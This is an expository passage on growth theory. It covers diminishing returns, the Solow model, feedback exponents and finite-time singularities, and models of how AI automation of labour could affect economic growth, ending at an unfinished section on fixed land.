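# When Economic Growth Explodes and When It Levels Off: Why Making a Fixed Input Variable Does Not Imply Runaway Growth

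## Inputs, output and diminishing returns

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. In growth theory, economists write output as the result of inputs such as labour, machines, buildings and land, describe how each input changes, and work out whether output climbs steadily, levels off or accelerates. In most of these models, the supply of labour does not respond to investment. A country cannot decide that in ten years it will have twice as many experienced engineers, the way it can with machines.

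Making a fixed input variable does not by itself imply runaway growth, though much of the recent interest in the subject comes from the inference that it does. The argument is that human labour and intelligence have been fixed inputs to production and research, and that advanced AI would make them producible. An economy could then use output to make more of them, get more output, and repeat, so growth would run away. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the relevant models, describes a strong form of this mechanism: machines build machines while their design improves, so that robots double in number in one year and triple in the next. It concludes that fully automating production would, on its own, raise the growth rate dramatically. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow just from the input becoming variable. The easiest way to see this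 is to look at capital, which has always been variable.

### From inputs to output

A production function is a rule that assigns an output to every combination of inputs. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software), L the quantity of labour, A productivity, and α a number between 0 and 1. Each exponent is an output elasticity, the percentage rise in output when that input rises by one percent and everything else stays fixed. With α = 0.35, one percent more capital gives about 0.35 percent more output, and one percent more labour gives about 0.65 percent more.

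The value 0.35 has a history. In 1927 the economist Paul Douglas charted American manufacturing output for 1899 to 1922 next to employment and fixed capital. The output curve ran between the other two, closer to labour, and he asked the mathematician Charles Cobb for a formula that would fit. As Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalled, their first estimate was 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital; later work, with some 3,500 observations from several countries, moved the figures to about 0.65 and 0.35. (The function itself was older. Biddle (2012), in *Retrospectives*, credits it to Knut Wicksell, and credits Cobb and Douglas with using it as a statistical tool.)

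Current American data imply a similar weight on capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives average growth in private business outside farming from 1987 to 2025 as 3.4 percent a year for capital, 1.4 percent for labour and 2.1 percent for the two combined. A weight of 0.35 on capital reproduces the combined figure (0.35 × 3.4 + 0.65 × 1.4 = 2.1), though any weight from roughly 0.3 to 0.4 would fit because the published numbers are rounded.

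Output grew by 2.9 percent a year in the same period, faster than the inputs. The difference, 0.9 percent after rounding, is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is A in the formula. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. It reflects not only new technology and ideas but also better management, the movement of workers to more productive firms, and measurement error.

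Returns to scale, which are easily confused with diminishing returns, describe how output changes when all inputs grow together. If doubling every input doubles output, returns to scale are constant; if it more than doubles output, they are increasing. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the sum of the exponents determines the returns to scale, so exponents of 0.35 and 0.65, which sum to 1, give constant returns. A simple argument for starting with constant returns is that a second Earth with the same people and machines ought to produce as much as the first. Cobb and Douglas at first assumed constant returns. After a colleague objected that they had assumed what they needed to prove, Douglas estimated the two exponents separately and found that their sum was very close to one.

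Diminishing returns occur when one input increases while the others stay fixed. If labour is fixed at 1 and output is K^0.35, where K is capital, the second unit of capital adds 0.27 to output, the third adds 0.19 and the ninth adds 0.09. The ninth machine is as good as the first, but it adds less because the same workers have to run all nine.

A function can have increasing returns to scale and diminishing returns to each input at the same time. Suppose the exponents are 0.5 on capital and 0.7 on labour. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by about 2.3, but if labour cannot grow, doubling capital multiplies output by only about 1.4. Growth therefore depends on the returns to the inputs that can expand. These inputs are usually called *accumulable*. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines an input as accumulable if reinvesting output can increase its stock, as it can for machines.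 A fixed input is one whose stock does not respond to investment, such as land or, in the short run, the human population.

The last tool is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become one percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use σ percent more machines per worker. The two inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), the longer first version of the survey, gives everyday examples of both. Bicycle frames and wheels are perfect complements, with σ = 0, because extra frames without extra wheels yield no extra bicycles. Factory-made and handmade goods are substitutes, and when the Industrial Revolution made factory-made goods plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

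The Cobb-Douglas function is the border case, σ = 1. Trammell and Korinek take today's value for capital and labour as a whole to be at most 1. If it is lower, the worked example below overstates how much capital can raise output, because when σ is below 1, the output of a given workforce has a finite limit no matter how many machines are added.

### A variable input that levels off

Robert Solow published the standard model of capital accumulation in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). Trevor Swan, an Australian economist, published the essentials in the same year, as Dimand and Spencer recount in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (2009). Solow was reacting to models by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which each unit of output required a fixed quantity of capital. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow said these models implied that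 a country with spare labour could double its growth rate simply by doubling its saving rate. He had found this implausible, though he could no longer remember exactly why.

His alternative needs very little machinery. Set productivity and labour to 1, so that Y = K^0.35. Each year people save 20 percent of output and turn it into new capital, while 5 percent of the existing capital wears out:

yearly change in K = 0.20 × K^0.35 − 0.05 × K

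(Solow's own version has a growing labour force and counts output after wear. Written per worker, it is the same equation, with the growth rate of the labour force where 0.05 stands here.)

Nothing in this equation limits capital directly. There is no shortage of materials and no cap on the number of machines, and people keep investing a fifth of everything they produce. The table shows the economy at different sizes of capital stock.

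| Capital | Output | New capital per year | Wear per year | Net change | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.15 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 1.62 | 0.32 | 0.20 | +0.12 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 0.40 | +0.01 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 2.64 | 0.53 | 0.80 | −0.27 | −1.7% |

Wear doubles whenever capital doubles. Output, and with it investment, rises by only 27 percent. At some point the two must meet, and the meeting point takes three lines of algebra:

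0.20 × K^0.35 = 0.05 × K

K^0.65 = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

K = 4^(1/0.65) ≈ 8.4, and so Y = 8.4^0.35 ≈ 2.1

Investment is 20 percent of the output of 2.11, or 0.42, and 5 percent of the capital of 8.44, also 0.42, wears out, so all investment goes into replacement. Capital moves toward this level whether the economy starts with less or more.

If the saving rate doubles to 40 percent, the second line becomes K^0.65 = 8, which gives capital of about 24.5 and output of about 3.06. Output is 45 percent higher, but producing it takes nearly three times the capital. Consumption rises only about 9 percent, from 1.69 to 1.84, because most of the extra output goes into maintaining the extra machines.

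In the first year after the change, output grows by 1.75 percent. Growth falls to 0.6 percent a year after 21 years, 0.2 percent after 50, and 0.03 percent after 100. Someone with only the first two decades of data could easily mistake this for permanently faster growth.

The model allows more growth than the example may suggest. Output still levels off, but how high it gets depends heavily on α. Doubling the saving rate multiplies final output by 2^(α/(1−α)), which is 1.45 for α = 0.35, 16 for α = 0.8, and about half a million for α = 0.95. In the last case the climb takes centuries, so nobody alive at the start would see growth end.

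Solow also found an exception in his third example, where capital and labour are substitutes, with σ = 2. The production function is Y = (a√K + √L)², where a measures how productive capital is. As capital accumulates, output per unit of capital falls toward a² but never below it. If the saving rate times a² exceeds the rate of wear, capital therefore grows forever. With the saving and wear rates used above, the threshold is a = 0.5. At a = 0.4 the economy levels off at an output of 25, while at a = 0.6 it keeps growing and its growth rate settles at 2.2 percent a year.

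Adding capital alone can sustain endless growth only if capital substitutes easily for other inputs and is productive enough to more than replace what wears out. Even then, the growth rate falls towards a constant.

### Level, growth rate and acceleration

In the ordinary version of the model, growth in total factor productivity (TFP), A, keeps output per worker rising. If TFP grows by 1 percent a year and α is 0.35, output per worker eventually grows by 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.5 percent a year, because higher productivity also leaves more output to invest. The saving rate does not appear in that expression. As Solow stressed in his lecture, a country that permanently raises its saving rate will have a higher level of output, and so must grow faster for a while, but its permanent growth rate will not change.

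Solow had also tried to measure the contributions of capital and technical change. Output per hour of work in the United States doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed about seven-eighths of the increase to technical change in the broadest sense. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 1987 to 2025 attribute a larger share to capital. Output per hour grew by 2.0 percent a year, with 0.9 points from more capital per hour and another 0.9 from TFP (changes in the make-up of the workforce account for most of the rest). These results conflict less than they seem to, because growth accounting counts all growth in capital per hour as capital's contribution, while in the model much of that capital would never have been accumulated without rising productivity.

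A claim that some change "will boost growth" can therefore mean a one-time rise in the level of output, a lasting rise in the growth rate, or a growth rate that keeps rising. In the next table, four economies start with an output of 1. The first grows by 2 percent a year. The second gains 45 percent immediately and then grows by 2 percent a year. The third grows by 3 percent a year. The fourth starts out growing by 2 percent a year, and its growth rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every year.

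| | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| One-time gain of 45%, then 2% | 2.2 | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| Steady 3% | 1.8 | 4.4 | 19.2 |
| Rate rises by 0.1 points a year | 1.8 | 8.8 | about 800 |

After twenty years, the economy with the one-time gain is still well ahead, and the other two economies are practically indistinguishable. After a century, those two are far apart. A jump in output, or faster growth than before, is therefore only weak evidence about which of the three changes is under way.

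The three also need different premises. The level can rise even with diminishing returns to the accumulable inputs. Investment alone can produce a lasting rise in the growth rate only if returns to those inputs are constant, at least once the inputs are abundant. With Y = 0.3 × K, for example, saving 20 percent gives growth of 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.05, or 1 percent a year, and saving 40 percent gives 7 percent. In a 2001 addendum to his lecture, Solow called constant returns to capital a "pinpoint assumption", one that must hold exactly, and he saw neither good evidence nor a convincing theoretical reason for it. His objection is weaker where σ is above 1, because returns then become constant on their own as capital accumulates.

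A growth rate that keeps rising requires further assumptions. *Explosive growth from AI automation* derives it mainly from increasing returns. Once AI workers make labour accumulable, investment can increase every input, better technology multiplies the yield of all of them, and each round of reinvestment is proportionally larger than the one before. The paper also has a version without increasing returns to scale. Both versions depend on assumptions beyond making a fixed input variable.

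Whether making a fixed input variable leads to runaway growth depends on how strong the feedback is, which inputs stay fixed, and how easily other inputs can replace them. In the Solow example, one percent more capital brings 0.35 percent more investment and one percent more wear, so the feedback weakens with each round. Labour stays fixed in that example, with an elasticity of 0.65. If machines could do all the work, natural resources would still be fixed, and Trammell and Korinek put the resources' share of income below 5 percent. Substitution matters because Solow's exception depended entirely on a σ above 1.

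Two economies can both have constant returns to capital and grow exponentially, but at very different speeds. Suppose output is proportional to capital, 20 percent of output is saved, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If a unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year, the economy doubles in about seventy years. If it produces one unit, the economy doubles in about five.

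## Plateau, exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time

A single number can describe the strength of a feedback loop. Let A be the level of whatever is growing (a stock of machines, an economy's technology, the efficiency of AI software), and suppose that

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is A's yearly rate of increase, k sets the overall speed, and p is the feedback exponent. Doubling A multiplies the yearly gain by 2^p. If p is 1, the gain doubles along with A and the percentage growth rate stays constant. If p is below 1, the percentage rate falls as A grows, and if p is above 1, it rises.

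To find A at a given date, divide both sides by A^p and integrate. Starting from A = 1, the result for any p except 1 is

A = (1 + (1 − p) × k × t)^(1/(1 − p))

and for p = 1 it is the exponential e^(kt). When p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A rises forever, as a power of time. When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks and hits zero at t = 1/((p − 1) × k). The outer exponent is then negative, so A goes to infinity at that date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Growth with p above 1 has the name hyperbolic, because the curve for p = 2 is a hyperbola.

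With k = 0.02 a year, all three paths in this table start out growing by 2 percent a year:

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After ten years the paths differ by about 2 percent, which would be hard to see in real data. With p = 1.5, the growth rate is 4 percent after 50 years, 20 percent after 90 and 200 percent after 99.

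Doubling times show how growth can reach infinity in finite time. With p = 1, every doubling takes 35 years. With p = 0.5, the first three take 41, 59 and 83 years. With p = 1.5, they take 29, 21 and 15 years, and each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. Because these times shrink by a constant factor, their sum is finite, and infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years.

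### Ceilings and S-curves

Even with p below 1, such as p = 0.5, A grows without limit instead of reaching a plateau, although its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. The Solow economy levelled off because its equation had a second term, the wear on machines, which rose faster than investment. Without wear, the same economy would have 58 units of capital after a century and still be growing, instead of settling near 8.4.

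The simplest way to add a ceiling is to multiply the growth equation by a factor that vanishes there:

dA/dt = k × A^p × (1 − A/C)

While A is far below the ceiling C, the factor is close to 1 and makes little difference. As A approaches C, growth slows to a stop. With p = 1, A follows the logistic curve, an S-shape that begins as an exponential. If C is 100 and k is 0.02, A reaches half the ceiling after about 230 years and 99 percent of it after about 460.

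Growth that starts out hyperbolic also follows an S-curve, but with a much steeper middle. With p = 1.5 and the same ceiling, A reaches 50 after 94 years and 99 after 119 years. After 50 years A is 3.85, compared with 4 without the ceiling, and after 70 years it is 9.6, compared with 11.1. Someone fitting a curve to those 70 years would see little sign of the ceiling and could wrongly extrapolate to infinity at year 100, even though the hyperbola would have described the rise much better than an exponential.

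In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) defends hyperbolic models on these grounds. A model can fit for a short time and still cover a very large range of levels. If the ceiling in the example were a million instead of a hundred, the hyperbola would stay accurate for less than thirty more years, but A would rise thousands of times further in that time.

Ord writes about AI that improves AI, and he thinks its ceiling could lie well below the limits of intelligence itself. For example, the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm. Training data may also lack the information that some skills require. There may also be a limit on how fast A can grow. A maximum yearly gain would make growth linear, and a maximum percentage rate would make it exponential.

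### The knife edge

Exponential growth lasts forever only if p is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Solow objected to a similar requirement that returns to capital be exactly constant. Robert Lucas had already noticed that slightly diminishing returns would make growth fade in a model that relied on constant returns. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, added that slightly increasing returns would make growth accelerate.

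Suppose output is K^1.05, so that 20 percent more capital brings a little over 21 percent more output. Economists might never detect such a small departure from constant returns. But if a country adds a tenth of its output to its capital each year, and its capital is worth about one year's output, its output becomes infinite in 1/(0.1 × 0.05), or about 200 years. If its capital is worth three years' output, this takes 600 years, which is still too soon for the model to be plausible. For output to stay finite for a million years, returns would have to be so close to constant that nobody could measure the difference.

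Exponential growth requires an exponent of exactly 1. This knife-edge condition is a strong objection to claims that growth will stay exponential forever, but a much weaker one to claims about the next century. With k = 0.02 and a starting level of 1, exponents of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 give levels of 6.7, 7.4 and 8.2 after 100 years. An economy's growth can therefore look exponential for a long time even if the exponent is only close to 1.

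Critics also use the knife edge to argue against forecasts of explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes the explosions forecast by Tom Davidson and by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu as a trivial consequence of these dynamics. But explosive growth doesn't require an exact value of p, since every p above 1 produces it. The critics can fairly ask why we should believe that p is above 1, and how far above 1 it is.

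The further p is above 1, the sooner growth reaches infinity. With k = 0.02, this takes 100 years if p is 1.5, 1,000 years if p is 1.05 and 5,000 years if p is 1.01. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that with k = 1 and an exponent of 1 + 1/n, the singularity comes at time n. It comes later as the exponent approaches 1, but still in finite time for any exponent above 1.

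Uncertainty about p therefore makes the timing very uncertain. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, took a wide published range for the strength of feedback in AI research and kept only the cases with p above 1. The median wait for a singularity was about 17 months, but in 7 percent of cases it was more than ten years. The average wait was infinite, because the wait grows without limit as p approaches 1. The paper presents these figures as an illustration of the mathematics, not a forecast.

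The economist Jakub Growiec extends the objection to every regular growth pattern, including the logistic curve, arguing that each requires at least one knife-edge condition. If he is right, needing such a condition is no reason to prefer a logistic curve to an exponential one.

### Between exponential and singular growth

Everything above assumes that the yearly gain is a power of A. Ord drops that assumption and writes

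dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any function that stays positive. At level A, a small further gain takes 1/f(A) years per unit. Adding up these waiting times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ 1/f(A) dA, from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular, meaning A reaches infinity at a finite date, exactly when this integral is finite. Super-exponential growth is a weaker condition that only requires the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, to rise without limit. For powers of A the two conditions coincide, because every exponent p above 1 meets both.

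The test is older than Ord's paper. Solow used the same integral in a 1994 footnote and remarked that it is infinite for some functions with increasing returns. Ord's main example of such a function is f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises forever, but so slowly that the integral is infinite. A grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially.

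Moravec had studied a slight variant, f(A) = A × (1 + log A), which is easier to compare with the earlier example because it can start from A = 1. With k = 0.02 it also starts out growing by 2 percent a year. The table gives the time each doubling takes:

| Doubling | Power law, p = 1.5 | A × (1 + log A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29 years | 26 years |
| 2nd | 21 years | 17 years |
| 3rd | 15 years | 13 years |
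| 4th | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10th | 1.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 100th | about a microsecond | 6 months |
| All doublings together | 100 years | no finite total |

For the first 93 years, the path that never reaches infinity is ahead of the one that does. It is at 5.6 after 50 years, when the other is at 4, and at 156 after 90 years, when the other is at 100. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range cannot show whether growth reaches infinity in finite time, unless one already knows the form of f. He still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion and weak returns as some evidence against one.

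Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would not reach infinity in finite time. The same is true of the economy in the earlier comparison whose growth rate rose by 0.1 percentage points every year.

Ord complains that recent models of AI improving itself blur this distinction, which economists had already drawn. Trammell and Korinek, following Philippe Aghion and colleagues, use "Type I" for a growth rate that rises without bound and "Type II" for infinite output in finite time.

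Ord illustrates how a function such as A log A might arise by imagining A AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. He concedes that the zone between exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time is narrow, and that duplicated work or increasingly scarce ideas could easily push growth out of it. He would have treated the matter as something of a footnote if feedback were continuous.

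### Feedback that runs in cycles

Each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time. A factory must be built before it can make machines, and an AI system must exist before it can help design its successor. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

Suppose A starts at 1, and each cycle takes one year and adds A² to A. In a differential equation with the same rule, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after exactly one year. With cycles, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after five years. After ten years it has 209 digits, but it is still finite.

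If every cycle takes the same amount of time, the total cannot become infinite in finite time, whatever rule determines the gains. By any given date, only a finite number of cycles have ended, and each has added a finite amount. The same holds if cycle times vary but never fall below some minimum, since such a loop cannot complete more cycles than one that always runs at the minimum.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, and for that the cycle times must shrink toward zero. They must also shrink fast enough. If successive cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time eventually passes every limit. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the total is two years. Ord's theorem combines this with a condition on the gains. A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

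- the cycle times add up to a finite number, and
- the gains add up to infinity.

Growth reaches infinity in finite time only if cycle times shrink fast enough, however large the gains. When they do, the gains can be tiny. Adding 1/n in the nth cycle is enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum.

Two of Ord's examples show that singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, can be much slower for decades than growth that is not singular. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in about two years and a month, but the growth is not singular. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth reaches infinity after about 100 years, but A rises only from 1 to about 3 in the first two years and is around 70 after 50 years.

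Doubling times can also mislead. When each one-year cycle adds A² to A, the average doubling time is a year in the first cycle and about a month in the fifth, and it keeps falling toward zero. Each cycle still takes a year, so there is no singularity.

### Machines that shorten their own cycle

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents an early model of a shrinking cycle. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would itself halve, to two years.

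Ord tells a simplified version. AI does the research that keeps computers getting faster, so each doubling of computer speed doubles the speed of the researchers and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Both conditions of the theorem hold, and speed goes to infinity after four years. This is the power law with p = 2, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

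Solomonoff's own equations also include spending on computers. At the highest level he considered, one year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human computer science community. He estimated that growth would reach infinity in about 4½ years at that level, 11 years with a tenth of the spending, and 21½ years with a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore made the wait less than five times as long.

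*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers that produce knowledge, which in turn makes computers more powerful. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, knowledge reaches infinity in finite time. Moravec was surprised by how little this took, but adding up the waiting times makes it less surprising. When power is proportional to knowledge, the nth unit of knowledge takes roughly 1/n as long as the first, and the total time grows without limit. When power is proportional to the square of knowledge, the nth unit takes roughly 1/n² as long. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65, the total time stays below about 1.65 times what the first unit took.

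Solomonoff's series cannot continue for long in reality. The tenth doubling would have to take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI development are very short. For example, an AI system may take seconds to rewrite the software that wraps around it. But Ord expects a short loop to run out of improvements quickly if slower parts, such as training runs that take months and chip-making equipment that takes decades to develop, stay the same.

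Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, in which ideas arrive continuously but strengthen the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. Any such delay, however short, rules out a singularity. They caution that their proof does not cover systems with an additional feedback channel that works instantly. The delay has to apply to whatever part of the feedback pushes p above 1, because an instantaneous part strong enough to do that alone would bring back the singularity.

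### Fast growth without a singularity

Growth can still be extremely fast with a minimum cycle time. Suppose that in the four-year example no doubling can take less than a month. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month each after that. Just before the original series would reach infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast.

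Li and colleagues' delayed model behaves much the same way. With a feedback exponent of about 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement about six months later.

Ord sketches how the limits might combine if each cycle raises capability by a fixed percentage. Progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once cycles can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, then levels off as capability approaches a ceiling. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount of capability, growth would become linear once cycles reached their minimum length.

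Ruling out a singularity barely weakens most forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects growth to actually reach infinity. Forecasters treat the singularity as a sign that the model must fail at some earlier date. Solomonoff had already read his own result this way, noting that his equations assumed an endless fall in the cost of computing, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. "Infinity is a bit high", he wrote, but he thought at least hundredfold growth in eleven years very likely. Ord's theorem is relevant to when the model fails, since a hyperbola should stop fitting once cycles stop getting shorter, even if the ceiling is still far away.

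Some measures can go to infinity without anything impossible happening. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable, its error rate falls to zero and the average time between its errors becomes infinite. Ord warns that the same is true of the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it could still lack other abilities.

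Whether growth counts as super-exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. But taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm goes to infinity at the same date.

Growth can matter a great deal without being super-exponential. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the growth curve would keep its shape but, as Ord notes, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did at the old pace.

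## What happens when labour can be produced like machines

Suppose firms could build workers, as robots or as AI systems running on computer chips, and keep adding more for as long as they were willing to pay. Labour would then be an accumulable input. Suppose also that technology stays the same, so any given combination of workers, machines and land produces what it did before. Whether output levels off, grows exponentially or goes to infinity then depends on a simple sum.

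### Adding up the elasticities

If an economy increases all its accumulable inputs by one percent, output rises by the sum of their output elasticities, in percent. With a constant saving rate, investment rises by the same percentage, while depreciation rises by one percent. If the elasticities sum to less than 1, depreciation gradually catches up with investment and growth stops. If they sum to exactly 1, investment and depreciation rise in proportion, and the economy grows at a constant percentage rate. If they sum to more than 1, investment exceeds depreciation by a growing margin, and output reaches infinity in finite time.

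To put numbers on this, let M be the combined stock of machines and artificial workers, d the sum of the elasticities, and B a constant that measures how productive the stock is:

Y = B × M^d

yearly change in M = 0.20 × Y − 0.05 × M

The saving and wear rates are those of the Solow example. With B = 1 and M = 1 at the start, the stock initially grows by 15 percent a year whatever d is. The table shows the size of M:

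| Years | d = 0.35 | d = 0.95 | d = 1 | d = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9 | 15 | 20 | 28 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 420 | 1,800 | 27,000 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 26,000 | 3.3 million | 4 × 10^16 |
| In the end | 8.4 | 10^12 | no limit | infinite after 115 years |

With d = 0.35 only machines accumulate, as in Solow's model. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, prove the rule for any number of inputs. If firms keep the accumulable inputs in fixed proportions and nothing wears out, output follows

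dY/dt ∝ Y^(2 − 1/d)

so the feedback exponent p of the previous section is 2 − 1/d, which is above 1 exactly when d is. Wear adds the plateau when d is below 1. It also adds a condition when d is above 1, because investment has to exceed wear at the start. With d = 1.05 and B = 0.24, it falls just short, and the economy shrinks.

With constant returns to scale and fixed technology, making labour producible can raise d from 0.35 to at most 1, which allows steady exponential growth but not an explosion. An explosion requires increasing returns from another source, and the usual candidate is technology that improves as output grows.

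### The AK model

When d is exactly 1, output is proportional to the accumulable stock:

Y = A × K

Economists call this the AK model. K is the capital stock, which now includes artificial workers, and A is the yearly output of one unit of that stock. The growth rate is the saving rate times A, minus the rate at which the stock wears out.

Human workers can remain in the model without changing the outcome. Trammell and Korinek start with machines that replace people perfectly, so output is AK plus a fixed contribution from human labour. As machines multiply, the human contribution becomes negligible, so growth approaches the AK rate and labour's share of income falls to zero. Imperfect replacement is also enough if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and machines are productive enough, as in Solow's exception.

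Machines can sustain growth without replacing people everywhere. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines build machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people. If the stock of machines grows by 15 percent a year and the elasticity of consumption with respect to machines is 0.35, consumption grows by about 5 percent a year, and labour keeps a constant share of income from consumer goods. This result assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function for consumer goods. If people and machines are instead complements in making those goods, the fixed number of people limits consumption.

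Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy that automates every human task within twenty years. Growth rises from about 2 percent a year to 18 percent, and wages fall to what a machine earns. Their growth rate comes from the AK model with one addition, which is that households choose how much to save:

growth = (A − impatience − wear) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

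Here η measures how reluctant households are to accept uneven consumption over time. The formula implies that they eventually save 56 percent of output. If they saved 20 percent, the economy would not grow at all, since 0.2 × 0.5 is 10 percent, just enough to offset wear. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the world's current saving rate at about 27 percent, which would give growth of 3.5 percent. So the 18 percent depends as much on a large rise in saving as on automation. Automation could cause such a rise, because it increases the return on saving and moves income from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But Trammell and Korinek note that higher interest rates can also lead people to save less.

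### What an artificial worker costs

The other number behind fast growth is A. It depends on the price of an artificial worker, because each dollar of investment produces more output when workers are cheaper.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it with a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour has an elasticity of 0.7 and capital 0.3. They set productivity to match the American economy of 2019, with about 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output, and keep it constant. If an artificial worker costs c dollars and s is the saving rate, the growth rate before wear is

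growth ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

The value of c, the cost per worker, comes from combining the price of AI chips with an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. This gives $15,000 per worker and, with a saving rate of 20 percent, growth of 30 percent a year. Technology never improves in this calculation, and returns to scale are constant.

Growth is sensitive to the price of a worker. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, a worker costs $150,000 and the same formula gives only 6 percent. *GATE* assumes that a dollar buys about half as much computing, which doubles the price to $30,000 and lowers growth to about 19 percent. The $15,000 also covers only the computing, not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each. Adding that to the price of every worker would lower growth to about 7 percent, and wear of 5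 percent would reduce it further to about 2 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu, however, expect the price of computing to keep halving about every two and a half years. They also point out that developers could copy their best system instead of hiring people of mixed ability. They accept the objection that doubling the number of workers may only produce more of the same goods, and that this extra output is worth less to a fixed population than to a growing one. But they reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology.

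In 2001, Robin Hanson put falling computer prices into a growth model. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, intelligent machines are at first so expensive that they take only the jobs where their advantage is greatest, but later they take most jobs. Output grows by 4.3 percent a year before this shift and by about 40 percent a year after it. The faster rate is roughly the rate at which Hanson assumed computing capacity improves, so his result depends heavily on that improvement continuing.

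Firms would start buying robots at prices far too high for a boom. Trammell and Korinek show that a robot able to do any job is worth building once capital per human worker exceeds the robot's price times α/(1 − α), where α is the elasticity of output with respect to ordinary equipment. In Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, capital per worker is about $390,000 and α is 0.3, so robots are worth building at any price below about $900,000. But the stock of robots and machines can keep growing without better technology only if the price is below about $200,000, assuming that 20 percent of output is saved and 5 percent of the stock wears out each year.

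Wages rise as technology improves, so Trammell and Korinek expect full automation eventually, even if robots never get cheaper, as long as they can be built at some finite cost.

### When land stays fixed

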